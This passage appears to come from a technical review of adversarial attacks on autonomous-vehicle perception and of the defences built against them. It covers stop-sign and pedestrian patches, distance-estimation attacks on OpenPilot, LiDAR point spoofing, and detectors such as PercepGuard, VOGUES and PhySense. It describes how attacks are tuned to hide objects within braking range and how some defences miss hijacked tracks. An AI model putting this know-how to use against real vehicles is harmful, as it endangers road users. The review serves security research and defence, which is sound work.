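The system has to detect the sign before the car comes within its stopping distance of it. Missing the sign at 40 metres is harmless if the detector finds it at 25 metres. Missing it at 5 metres hardly matters either, because by then the car is already braking or can't stop in time.

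Take SIB against YOLOv3 at 30 mph. The car must start braking 15 metres before the line. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames. The car covers those 5 metres in 0.37 seconds, which is about 7 frames at 20 frames per second. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance that the detector misses the sign in all seven is

$$0.096^7 \approx 0.00000008$$

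If instead the misses are fully correlated, so that the detector finds the sign in either all seven frames or none, the chance of missing it in every frame is 9.6%. The average detection rate is the same in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of more than a million.

The tracker complicates the effect of correlation because, with Apollo's settings, it needs four detections in a row to confirm a track. If we ignore earlier detections, independent misses would prevent this in about 14% of approaches, compared with 9.6% for fully correlated misses. If the sign already has a track, the attacker needs six misses in a row to delete it. Independent misses would do that about 1.5 times in a million, and fully correlated misses 9.6% of the time. Scattered misses can therefore delay a new track, but only a run of misses can delete an existing one.

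The simulation dropped detections at random, using one rate for each distance range, and did not model clusters of misses within a range. Misses probably do cluster on a real road because consecutive frames are so similar. The simulation may therefore understate how often an attack removes an existing track.

### Attacks designed around the car

Wang and colleagues identified two reasons why the original attacks had failed. The first was that the attacks sampled image sizes evenly, whereas a camera records some sizes more often than others during a real approach. Wang and colleagues instead weighted each size $s$ by $1/s^2$ to match how often the camera records it.

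The second reason was the range of distances. A patch has limited space for its pattern, and making it work at every distance can weaken it at those where the car can still stop. Simulation tests of two versions of RP2 showed this. One was made for signs 30 to 100 pixels in size, the other for signs 30 to 416 pixels. The wide-range version hid the sign in 98.6% of frames between 4 and 5 metres, where the car can no longer stop, but in at most 1% of frames between 10 and 20 metres. The narrow-range version hid the sign in only 6.7% of frames between 4 and 5 metres, but in 68.3% between 10 and 15 metres and 81.1% between 15 and 20.

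Their redesigned attack, SysAdv, therefore concentrates on the "system-critical range", from the distance where the detector starts to find an unaltered sign to the minimum braking distance. The table gives the violation rates when they changed the size weights, the range, or both.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New weights | New range | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
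| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

With both changes, the average violation rate rose from zero to 72%. The abstract calls this an increase of "around 70%", which must mean percentage points, since a relative increase from zero is undefined. The paper's figures for the detector are relative increases, such as a 122% rise in attack success within the system-critical range. In percentage points, attack success rose by 18 on average over all distances and by 38 within that range, while violations rose by 72.

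RP2 is the clearest example of how poorly the overall average success rate predicts the violation rate. With the new weights alone, its average success rose from 71.2% to 74.2%, but its violation rate rose from 0% to 90%. Between 15 and 20 metres, success rose from 65.4% to 99.3%.

Whether the car stops depends on its speed as well as on the patch. At 35 mph, the car has to brake by 20 metres from the sign, and the redesigned FTE patch made it fail to stop in every run. At 25 mph, it can wait until about 10 metres, and the patch hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 15 and 10 metres. The basic form of the patch caused no violations at 25 mph, and the 10% violation rate in the table required further modifications.

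The comparison includes only the speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, so it omits YOLOv2 above 25 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. This implies that the car sometimes failed to stop for unaltered signs at those speeds, which is hard to reconcile with the first set of results, where no such violations are listed at any of the three speeds. But failures at higher speeds make physical sense, because a car that needs 20 metres to stop can't rely on a detector that only works within 20 metres.

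### Did the system absorb the errors, or were the attacks weak?

The original zeros could mean that a complete driving system tolerates the errors of a single model, or that the attacks were poor. The measurements support the first explanation for one attack and the second for another.

The RP2 attack was weak in the critical range, which is roughly 10 to 20 metres at 25 mph. YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign there slightly more often than the unaltered one (76.2% against 71.3% in the nearer half, and 34.6% against 31.3% in the farther half), so the rest of the system had no extra errors to compensate for.

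FTE against YOLOv5 is a better example of tolerance. The attack raised the share of missed frames from 47.7% to 96.1% between 30 and 35 metres, and from 10.6% to 51.6% between 25 and 30 metres. Between 20 and 25 metres, the detector still found the sign in 88.2% of frames, which was just early enough for the car to stop at 35 mph.

Trackers that keep tracks for longer can tolerate even more missed detections. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack that succeeds in 98% of frames may still leave the tracker's output unaffected. If the tracker deletes a track only after 60 missed frames in a row, and the frames are independent, such an attack succeeds in every frame of a given 60-frame run only 30% of the time ($0.98^{60} \approx 0.30$). Correlated misses would make the attack much more effective.

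But the tolerance has narrow limits, even for the original attacks. When Wang and colleagues assumed gentle braking at 35 mph, the unmodified FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. With hard braking, both rates were zero. A car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from 36 metres, where YOLOv5 often misses even an unaltered one. Wang and colleagues give no attack-free violation rate for gentle braking, so the patch may not have caused some of these violations.

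An unmodified attack on pedestrian detection, which uses a T-shirt pattern to hide the wearer from the detector, also succeeded. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average across three detectors and three speeds, and in 82% after the researchers redesigned the pattern. At 30 mph, the original pattern led to a collision in every run with YOLOv2 but in 10% of runs with YOLOv5. There is no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt either. The researchers added the patterns to real videos digitally rather than printing them.

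Production cars have another way to tolerate errors. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), led by the same first author as the stop-sign study, tested published attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but they did not generalise across systems, and overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store a sign's position once they recognise it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to prevent recognition throughout the car's approach. Storing the position can also make a false sign more effective, because one brief recognition may be enough.

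Most plausibly, the system tolerates early or brief misses, but not an attack that hides the object throughout the critical range. The original zeros are therefore weak evidence of how the car would fare against a competent attacker. The 70% is also limited to one simulated system with a camera, a known detector and good weather. Wang and colleagues did not test a real vehicle. They suggest that cross-checking with LiDAR might make such attacks harder.

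### Detector scores that misjudge the danger

The gap extends beyond stop signs. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) attacked two detectors that estimate the 3D positions of objects from a pair of cameras. They passed the resulting boxes to a motion planner and measured how often it found a path, how often that path led to a collision and how often the vehicle reached its goal safely. They compared these results with the loss of detection precision.

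They describe the two kinds of damage as "decoupled", meaning that the size of the loss in precision did not reliably indicate the size of the safety risk. They again attribute this to the location of the errors. Attacks that change every pixel slightly tended to create false objects beside the road, which greatly reduced precision but seldom affected the vehicle's path.

For example, suppose a detector finds all ten real cars in a scene and reports ten false ones on the pavement. Its precision is only 50%, but the planner may not need to change anything. If it finds nine of the ten cars and reports no false ones, its precision is 100%, but the car it missed may be the one directly ahead.

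This setup was simpler than a working vehicle. A separate classifier decided which objects were moving, and the planner worked on recorded scenes, so the vehicle's actions could not change what the cameras recorded next. Even so, the result agrees with a closed-loop demonstration by Shen and colleagues, who tested stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting and found that results for the detector and for the vehicle often contradicted each other.

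Attacks can also distort distance estimates. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the neural network that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. They altered only the part of each video frame that showed that vehicle. The strongest attack caused an average error of 34.5 metres when the vehicle was within 20 metres, so a car 15 metres ahead could appear to be nearly 50 metres ahead. The average error was only 8 to 9 metres when the vehicle was further away.

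Here the errors were largest at close range, whereas the printed stop-sign patches usually worked best from far away. Chen and colleagues suggest that a nearby vehicle fills more of the image, which gives the attacker more pixels to change. The attack could also alter each frame separately, while a printed patch has to work from every distance.

An error of this size at close range looks more dangerous than a missed sign at 40 metres. The results show a serious fault in the component, but the researchers used recorded video and did not measure whether OpenPilot would have accelerated, braked too late or corrected itself.

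The defences they tested have the same uncertainty. Training the model on a mixture of attacks reduced the 34.5-metre error to 5.8 metres. However, when they added ordinary random noise to the images, the retrained model underestimated distances between 60 and 80 metres by an average of 43 metres, while the original model's average error was 0.14 metres. With a 43-metre error, a vehicle 70 metres away would seem to be 27 metres away, which might cause needless braking. The retrained model's errors in that range were below 2 metres under the other attacks, so this may be an isolated fault. But a test limited to nearby vehicles would have missed it.

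### Driving models without a separate detector

End-to-end models do not output the same list of detections to count, so researchers have to measure the driving itself. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) did this for two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. Its three attacks disturbed only the cameras and required no access to the driving models. Two imitated the blur from sound waves and the coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, both of which Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated. The third digitally inserted patterns that detectors mistake for objects.

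The researchers scored each drive as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every violation. The penalty was 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The simulation ran at 20 frames per second, and they attacked every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame.

| Model | Disturbance | No attack | Every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
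|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | Blur | 100 | 0.13 | 18 | 36 |
| Transfuser | Strong stripes | 100 | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser | Blur | 74.2 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Interfuser | Strong stripes | 74.2 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur severely impaired both models' driving. Interfuser drove an average of 5.1 metres from the centre of its lane and completed only 9% of the route. Blur in every eleventh frame, about twice a second, was enough to reduce Transfuser's score to 36. Both models also use LiDAR, which the attacks did not alter, so a second working sensor did not prevent the failures.

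The less extreme results are hard to interpret. Strong stripes in every fourth frame did not lower Transfuser's score, but the same stripes in every eleventh frame reduced it to 21.6. Three of Interfuser's attacked drives scored 100, well above its result without an attack. All the drives used the same 1,130-metre route, and many of the scores look like the outcome of a single drive. For instance, 36 is exactly the score for a completed route with two vehicle collisions. Without repeated drives, one cannot separate the attack's effect from chance encounters in traffic.

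A score for the whole drive can also hide a safety failure. Interfuser has a safety controller that limits its actions, and Sahu and colleagues credit this controller for Interfuser's generally smaller losses under attack. The controller also made the car so cautious that, without any attack, it ran out of time after 74.2% of the route, scoring 74.2 with no violations. With occasional blur, the car finished the route but incurred a penalty that matches running one red light, which left it with a similar score of 70.

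Sahu and colleagues also built an attack detector that compares overlapping images from three cameras at two consecutive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it was trained on the same three attacks it was tested on, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. They also did not connect it to a driving model, so its perfect score is another component-level result. Nobody has yet measured whether an alarm would come early enough to prevent a crash, or determined how the car should respond to the alarm.

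### How often researchers test the vehicle

In 2022, Shen and colleagues counted how many studies measured effects on the vehicle. The 53 papers they reviewed contained 63 entries for attacks and defences, and only 16 of these, or 25.4%, included a system-level evaluation. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. Earlier surveys found system-level tests in all attack studies on drones and in 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition. Expense and effort partly explain the difference. Shen and colleagues put the price of a research vehicle at about $250,000, and a simulator needs considerable work before it can reproduce an attack.

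A newer review, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, does not provide a comparable percentage. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) found 9,748 papers from January 2017 to January 2024. They filtered these by venue, title and abstract, followed citations to find others, and read 50 papers in full. Only 21 met their criteria, and some of those concerned drones. The review appeared in June 2026, but its search ended more than two years earlier, so it cannot show whether testing has since become more common.

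The 21 papers show that attacks designed to cause system-level failures can succeed. One attack, SlowTrack, caused crashes in 95% of cases by flooding the perception system with false boxes until it ran too slowly. But Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded papers that reported no system-level failure, even if the researchers had tested their attack on a vehicle. We therefore cannot use their collection to estimate how often a fooled model leads to a failure.

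## How can a camera system check what an object is against how it moves and how it is built?

A camera system can classify an object a second time, using its movement or its visible parts, and raise an alarm if the result does not fit the detector's output. This check can expose an attack without finding the patch or noise that misled the detector, as long as some of the evidence from movement or parts still conflicts with the detector's label.

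Suppose the ego vehicle is following a car 15 metres ahead, both travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second). A screen on the back of the lead car shows a pattern that makes the detector report a pedestrian, and the planner may brake hard in moving traffic. Three designs from 2023 and 2024 would each detect this error in a different way. How well a check works is measured by its detection rate, the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, and its false alarm rate, the share of attack-free cases that trigger one.

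### Checking the label against the movement

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, described PercepGuard, which predicts an object's class from its track alone and ignores the pixels. In each frame $i$, the track contains a box $b_i = (x_i, y_i, h_i, w_i)$, the position of its centre, its height and its width. A recurrent neural network processes the boxes in order and keeps a running summary $g_i$, a list of numbers that it updates with every new box:

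$$g_i = R_\theta(b_i, g_{i-1}), \qquad c' = \arg\max_k C_k(g_i)$$

Here $R_\theta$ is the learned update, $C_k$ is a final layer's score for class $k$, and $c'$ is the class with the highest score. After a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm whenever $c'$ differs from the detector's class.

The network learns typical patterns from driving videos. In BDD100K, a large American dataset, cars tend to appear in the centre of the image and pedestrians at the sides, more often on the right. As the ego vehicle drives forward, a pedestrian on the pavement drifts from the centre of the image towards the edge, while a car ahead stays in the same place. These patterns come from traffic in one country, and Man and colleagues advise against using a network trained on BDD100K in the UK.

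In the example, the box stays in the centre, is wider than it is tall and hardly changes in size. A real pedestrian standing 15 metres ahead would be 8.3 metres away after half a second, and their box would be about 80% taller. The network should therefore predict "car", which contradicts the detector's "pedestrian".

The movement of a box is ambiguous if the ego vehicle's speed is unknown. The box of a pedestrian standing in front of a stationary vehicle also stays in the centre. PercepGuard can therefore take the ego vehicle's velocity as three more inputs per frame. On attack-free data from a driving simulator, adding velocity barely changed the accuracy of about 92%. Velocity helps mainly against an attacker who knows about the check and also changes the shape of the boxes.

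In digital tests on BDD100K, patches made the detector label cars as people in 83% to 93% of cases, depending on patch size. Man and colleagues report that the check caught at least 99.6% of attacks when the attackers did not know about it, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Four or five frames were enough for a reliable prediction. They convert this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but the test videos had only 5 frames per second, so five frames covered nearly a second. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, and the test does not show that such a short clip would be enough.

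For the road tests, the team mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a vehicle or put a small projector on the dashboard of the car behind it. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%. Some of the attacks used patterns designed to evade the check, and others used pictures of people or stop signs. Both misses were pictures of people, shown while the two vehicles moved at 2 mph, which is a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

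The 96% detection rate might be lower for a steadier attack. The attacks made the detector's boxes jump about more than in the digital tests, which Man and colleagues say partly explains the high rate. They also give no false alarm rate for these drives. Their network was trained on simulated data, and in a separate test a network trained in the simulator raised false alarms on 17% of objects in real videos.

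### Checking the box against the parts

VOGUES, the 2024 design by Muller and colleagues, starts from a different regularity. Every tracked object should have visible parts, and every set of parts should belong to a tracked object. The check has four steps:

1. A neural network crops each object out of the image. VOGUES uses one type of network for vehicles, which appear at many angles, and another for pedestrians, who are often far away or in a crowd.
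2. A pose-estimation model marks key points on each cropped object. For a person, these are points on the head, torso and limbs. For a vehicle, there are up to 20, such as the wheels, the bumpers and the edges of the licence plate. The model leaves out points that something else hides.
3. VOGUES draws a box around each set of parts and compares it with the tracked boxes of the same class. A pair can match if its overlap (IoU) is at least 0.5. If no one-to-one assignment uses up all the boxes and all the sets of parts, VOGUES raises an alarm.
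4. A recurrent network predicts where the parts should be next, given the previous frames. If the measured parts fit the prediction poorly, there is also an alarm.

If the third step only checked whether the parts lie inside the tracked box, an attacker could defeat it by enlarging a parked car's box until it reaches into the ego vehicle's lane. The box would still contain all the parts, but the IoU would fall. The fourth step is for attackers who try to move the parts as well as the box. Some key points, such as the head and neck, are harder to manipulate than others, so falsified poses tend to look contorted.

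The third step is enough to catch the car labelled as a pedestrian. The only tracked box is labelled "pedestrian", but the only parts found are a car's wheels and bumpers, so the boxes and parts don't match for either class. VOGUES can raise the alarm after a single frame, even if nothing is moving.

In digital tests using 19,562 images and 197 driving videos, VOGUES detected 99.49% of attacks on pedestrians and 100% of attacks on vehicles. The rates were the same for hijacked tracks, suppressed tracks, wrong classes and deleted objects. Muller and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not disturb part estimation. However, they describe the attacks as changes to the output, such as moving a track by 200 pixels or deleting the most confident detection. If the images were unchanged, the attacks could not have affected the pose model, and the rates would have been the same across attacks even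 if that model were vulnerable to altered images.

The physical tests are therefore more informative. Muller and colleagues filmed 101 successful attacks that used a projector or a screen. VOGUES detected all 32 attacks on pedestrians and, judging by the published percentages, 63 of the 69 on vehicles. That is 94% overall, but the pedestrian videos came from a surveillance camera at a building entrance, so the rate for driving alone is about 91%. The missed attacks were similar to one another, for example involving distant vehicles in the dark.

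The false alarm rate was 1.78% on 1,600 driving samples and 2.98% on 1,442 surveillance samples. The paper also gives an overall rate of 3.29%, which is higher than both, but pooling the samples would give about 2.3%. Most false alarms came from the pose model, which sometimes found two sets of parts for one object.

VOGUES cannot detect objects created by an attacker, and Muller and colleagues exclude them from its scope. A realistic projection of a pedestrian has a head and limbs in the right places, so the outputs of the detector and the pose model match. Muller and colleagues point out that such images can also look real to people. Objects with irregular shapes, such as trees, are also difficult because someone has to define which parts they should have.

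### Combining size, texture and behaviour

PercepGuard and VOGUES can report an error, but neither is built to correct the label. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines several kinds of evidence to produce a second label, which can be used both to detect an error and to correct it.

PhySense first lifts each detection from two dimensions to three. A neural network estimates the eight corners of a 3D box from the camera image, and PhySense calculates the object's velocity and acceleration from the position $c$ of the box's centre. At a frame rate $f$, the acceleration in one direction is

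$$a(t) = f^2\left[c(t) - 2c(t - 1/f) + c(t - 2/f)\right]$$

This calculation magnifies small errors. At 5 frames per second, an error of 10 centimetres in the middle position changes the calculated acceleration by 5 metres per second squared, which is close to hard braking. Yu and colleagues leave out vertical movement because it is usually so small that measurement noise would outweigh it.

PhySense then collects four kinds of evidence about what the object is:

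- Size. Existing datasets show how often each class has a given length, width or height. For example, suppose 80% of cars but only 1% of pedestrians fall into a certain range of widths, and cars are three times as common. By Bayes' rule, an object in that range is a car with a probability of 99.6%.
- Texture. PhySense samples eight small regions inside the box and records how each pixel's brightness compares with that of its neighbours. A classifier turns these patterns into a probability for each class, since metal and clothing look different at this scale.
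- Behaviour. A recurrent network estimates what the object is doing, such as turning left, from its recent positions, speeds, accelerations and sizes. Simple physical rules then remove behaviours that the measured movement rules out.
- Interactions. If two objects would reach the same point at nearly the same time, they will probably react to each other. Rules describe 25 such relationships, for instance a vehicle that yields to a cyclist.

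A conditional random field combines the evidence. This is a statistical model that chooses labels for several connected objects together. Each object is a node in a graph, and each interaction is a link between two nodes. In slightly condensed form, PhySense looks for the labels $y$ with the highest score

$$E(y) = \sum_k \left[\sum_f p(y_k \mid f) + w_1(y_k)\sum_{b \in B(y_k)} p_b(k)\right] + \sum_{(k,j)} w_2(y_k, y_j)$$

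The terms in the square brackets are unary, meaning each depends on one object's label. They add up the probabilities from size and texture (the features $f$) and the probabilities $p_b(k)$ that object $k$ shows a behaviour typical of that label. The last term is pairwise, so it depends on the labels of both objects in every interacting pair. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned from data, so the model can give behaviour more influence for one class than for another.

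As an example with invented numbers, suppose the screen hides most of the car's metal surface, and the unary terms add up to 1.3 for "pedestrian" and 1.2 for "car". Another car is following at a constant distance. If the learned weight is 0.6 for two interacting cars and 0.1 for a pedestrian and a car, the totals are 1.8 for "car" and 1.4 for "pedestrian", so including the second car's behaviour corrects the first car's label.

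To save time, PhySense keeps an object's label from earlier frames if its own result agreed with the detector's. It then concentrates on new objects and those where the two results differ.

According to its paper, PhySense detects and corrects over 99% of misclassified objects. The table shows the results for large patches on two real datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and on videos from the CARLA simulator.

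| Dataset | Misclassified objects | Detected | Label corrected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 15,810 | 99.65% | 98.34% | 5.14% |
| KITTI | 3,737 | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| CARLA | 13,089 | 99.88% | 98.86% | 5.05% |

The claim holds for detection on all three datasets, but for correction only on KITTI. Detection is easier because any disagreement with the detector counts, even if PhySense's label is wrong too. Most of PhySense's errors confuse cars with trucks, which seldom matters for driving. The paper's false negative rate of 5.43% on nuScenes is hard to reconcile with its correction rate of 98.34%. It defines false negatives as objects that both the detector and PhySense mislabel, and that correction rate allows at most 1.66%.

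Yu and colleagues also measured the contribution of each kind of evidence by removing one at a time and retraining. PhySense corrected 88.6% of labels without interactions, 87.0% without texture, 83.3% without behaviour and 70.2% without size. Size was therefore the most useful evidence, but a single camera cannot measure it directly, because a car 1.8 metres wide at 30 metres covers the same width in the image as a person 0.6 metres wide at 10 metres. The 3D network has to infer the distance from other cues, and an attack that disturbs those cues could also falsify the size.

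The team also tested PhySense on the road, over 8.6 hours of driving in a Tesla Model 3. They attacked a small two-door car and an SUV in car parks, in residential areas and on main roads. Besides screens and projectors, they used printed patches, which sunlight does not wash out. Man and colleagues had been able to test on a street only at night, because daylight overwhelmed their screen and projector.

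Yu and colleagues also ran PercepGuard on their own data. It detected 95.9% of the attacks, close to the original result, but its false alarm rate was 23.3% instead of 5%. They suggest that the attacks had distorted some of the boxes used for training, which biased the network towards vehicles. Gaps in a track also made objects seem to jump, so cyclists appeared to move as fast as cars. Muller and colleagues had found a false alarm rate of 5% when they tested PercepGuard on BDD100K, so the higher rate is probably due more to the data and training than to the basic idea. Still, it suggests the low rate may not carry over to another vehicle without careful retraining.

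### A hijacked track that moves like a car

Suppose the detector labels the car ahead correctly, but an attacker has hijacked the car's track so that it seems to change lanes. The ego vehicle may then accelerate towards a car that is still in front of it.

PercepGuard would predict "car" from this track, which matches the detector's label, so it would raise no alarm. Man and colleagues had suggested that PercepGuard might detect hijacking, because it would be hard to keep the false movement plausible with a patch fixed to an object. Muller and colleagues tested this by moving vehicles' tracks 200 pixels to the left or right, and PercepGuard detected none of the attacks. Several researchers worked on both designs, so the result is unlikely to come from a careless test of a rival's system. Two other defences also detected none of the attacks. SCEME checks whether the objects in a frame belong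 together, and KEMLP applies logical rules to attributes such as a sign's shape.

PhySense also compares labels, and a hijacked car still has the size and behaviour of a car. The texture samples might reveal the attack, because the displaced box could contain road surface instead of metal. But that would be a side effect, since no part of the design tests whether the box is in the right place.

VOGUES does test this. When a track is hijacked, the tracked box moves away from the real car, while the wheels and bumpers stay with it. In the earlier example, the box was 100 pixels wide and was 15 pixels away from the car's true position in the first frame and 39 in the second. If the parts fill the car's true box exactly, their IoU with the tracked box is 0.74 in the first frame and 0.44 in the second, so VOGUES would raise an alarm in the second frame. In the physical tests, it detected 90.9%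 of hijacking attacks on vehicles.

With a threshold of 0.5, VOGUES would accept the 0.3-metre shift from the earlier example, which is enough to make a parked car appear to pull into the lane. It can therefore detect a track that has left its object, but it may miss a small shift that misleads the predictor. The digital tests used 200-pixel shifts, so they would not have revealed this. A stricter threshold would catch more small-shift attacks but would also cause more false alarms, because the box around a set of parts never fits the tracked box perfectly.

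When an attack hides an object completely, PercepGuard has no track to check and PhySense has no detection, but VOGUES can still find a set of parts without a bounding box. If a moving car carries a picture of a person, VOGUES finds a head and limbs that match the detection, whereas PercepGuard can flag the "person" for travelling at 30 mph.

Muller and colleagues recommend combining VOGUES with other defences for this reason, but doing so would increase false alarms. If PercepGuard raises a false alarm in 5% of cases and VOGUES in 1.78%, and their errors are independent, at least one of them would raise a false alarm in 6.7% of cases.

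### Agreement between models and agreement with physics

It is also possible to compare two models without any assumption about how objects move or what parts they have. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Two results agree if they have the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently, for example with an IoU above 0.5. If the models report $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ objects and agree on $n$ of them, the consistency score simplifies to

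$$C = \frac{2n}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

With 10 detected objects, 8 outlined objects and 6 agreements, the score is 0.67. The check raises an alarm if the score falls below a chosen threshold.

The researchers attacked one model at a time by changing the pixels of 1,000 BDD100K images by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. For one pair of models, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.1 under attacks on the detector and to 0.06 under attacks on the segmentation model. Across 30 pairs, they measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an attacked image receives a more suspicious score than a clean one. The area was above 85% for every pair and 99.9% for the best ones. The paper's conclusion calls the 99.9% a detection rate, but a detection rate depends on the threshold and means little without the false alarm rate at that threshold.

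Surprisingly, the best pairs consisted of similar models. An attack on one detector reduced its precision score (mAP) from 30.2 to 0.18 and that of a closely related segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two models failed in different ways. For example, the detector reported many more false objects. Their outputs still disagreed, so the check can work even if neither model is right.

This attack damages the output for the whole image, which is much easier to notice than one wrong label. Suppose both models find the same 20 objects in a busy street and disagree only about the car with the screen. The score is then 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images and raises no alarm. The researchers do report that their check detected a physical patch aimed at traffic signs. The score is defined for the whole image, and scoring each object separately might help with the mislabelled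 car.

Two models can also agree on something physically impossible. If the screen shows a photograph of a person, a detector and a segmentation model may both report a person, which correctly describes the picture. The contradiction appears only when the system considers that this person is moving as fast as the traffic.

All three physical checks also rely on learned models, so the difference is one of degree. The matching step in VOGUES compares a tracker's output with that of a pose model that analyses the same image. Unlike the segmentation check, VOGUES also checks that the parts suit the class and move plausibly. PhySense estimates size and speed with a network that also uses the camera image, so one attack could in principle affect both the label and the evidence against it. PercepGuard's velocity input is more independent because it comes from a speed sensor or satellite positioning,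 which a pattern on the car ahead cannot change.

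## How can a LiDAR detection be checked against the way light travels?

A laser beam stops at the first solid surface it hits, so a real car leaves an empty region behind it in the point cloud. It also returns more points the closer it is. A fake car made of a few injected points breaks these rules, even if the object detector is confident that it is a car. Defences that check for broken rules caught most of the fakes in their designers' experiments, but most of these defences rely on the attacker being unable to inject more than a few hundred points.

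### How 60 points become a car

A LiDAR calculates the distance to a surface as $d = c\,\Delta t/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $\Delta t$ is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its reflection. The timing of a spoofed pulse therefore determines where the false point appears. LiDARs normally keep only the strongest return on each beam, so the false point replaces the real one.

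*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reports an attack that could reliably inject up to 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees. A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, but an earlier attack had fooled Apollo's detector with only 60. Sun, Cao and colleagues noticed that real cars also return few points when they are far away or partly hidden by another vehicle, and a useful detector has to recognise these cars too. To test whether this explained the attack, they took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 metres away and placed them 5 to 8 metres from the ego vehicle. Three detectors of different designs found all of these cars, with almost unchanged confidence.

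Such cars are physically impossible, because if most of a car is missing from the scan, something in front must be hiding it, and a nearby car cannot be as sparse as a distant one. The detectors still accept them because they mainly analyse the object's own points and give little weight to its surroundings or distance. An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about the model. Fake cars with more than 60 points fooled all three detectors in over 80% of scans.

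Sun and colleagues tried to make the detectors more robust by adding fake cars to the training data, but this helped only a little. The attack success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% for one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% for another. Detection of the hardest real cars, many of them partly hidden, also became more than 10% worse.

### What a solid body does to laser beams

Suppose neighbouring beams are separated by a horizontal angle $\Delta\theta$ and a vertical angle $\Delta\phi$, both in radians. The number of beams that hit a surface of width $w$ and height $h$ at distance $r$ is roughly

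$$N \approx \frac{w\,h}{r^2\,\Delta\theta\,\Delta\phi}$$

so an object at twice the distance returns a quarter as many points. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, counted the points in KITTI, which was recorded with a 64-beam LiDAR. Cars returned 2,040 points on average at 5 to 10 metres and 208 at 20 to 25 metres. That is a factor of 9.8, close to the 9 that the formula predicts for the middle of each range. Pedestrians at 5 to 10 metres returned only 455, which makes them much easier to imitate with 200 points.

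The empty region behind an object follows from similar triangles. Put the LiDAR at height $H$ above flat ground and an object of height $h$ at distance $r$, measured to its far edge. The lowest beam that clears the object just touches its top. On the way there it drops by $H - h$ over $r$ metres, and it has to drop by another $h$ to reach the ground. If this takes a further distance $l$, then

$$\frac{l}{h} = \frac{r}{H-h}, \qquad l = \frac{r\,h}{H-h} \quad (h < H)$$

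With a LiDAR 1.8 metres above the ground and an object 10 metres away, the empty region behind the object is 12.5 metres long if the object is 1.0 metre tall and 50 metres long if it is 1.5 metres tall. If the object is as tall as the sensor's height above the ground, the region extends to the limit of the sensor's range.

The length of the empty region is very sensitive to errors in the object's height when the object is nearly as tall as the sensor. The region behind the 1.5-metre object is 41 metres long if the object is really 1.45 metres tall, and 62 metres long if it is 1.55 metres tall. Testing whether the space directly behind the object is empty is therefore more useful than testing where the empty space ends.

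Slopes add to the error. A constant slope does not matter, since the vehicle tilts with the road, but a change of slope does. If the road behind the object rises with gradient $s$, the length becomes

$$l = \frac{r\,h}{H-h+r\,s}$$

For the 1.5-metre object, a 5% upward slope shortens the region from 50 metres to 19, while a 3% downward slope makes it endless. On the upward slope, a test that assumes flat ground and uses a top-down view would treat the road surface between 19 and 50 metres as evidence against a real car. Hau and colleagues give no separate results for slopes.

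An empty region is also weak evidence where the LiDAR measures few points anyway. On open road, a patch of 2 by 2 metres contained 859 points at 5 to 10 metres but only 10 at 45 to 50 metres. Conversely, neighbouring objects can put points in a region that should be empty. Beams that pass over a low object can hit a van behind it, and seen from above, the van's points lie inside the low object's empty region. When Hau and colleagues examined 120 KITTI scenes by hand, they found an identifiable empty region for 597 of 607 objects, but for only 41 of 45 pedestrians. For example, a person standing directly in front of a vehicle has no clear region of their own.

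### Tests on a single scan

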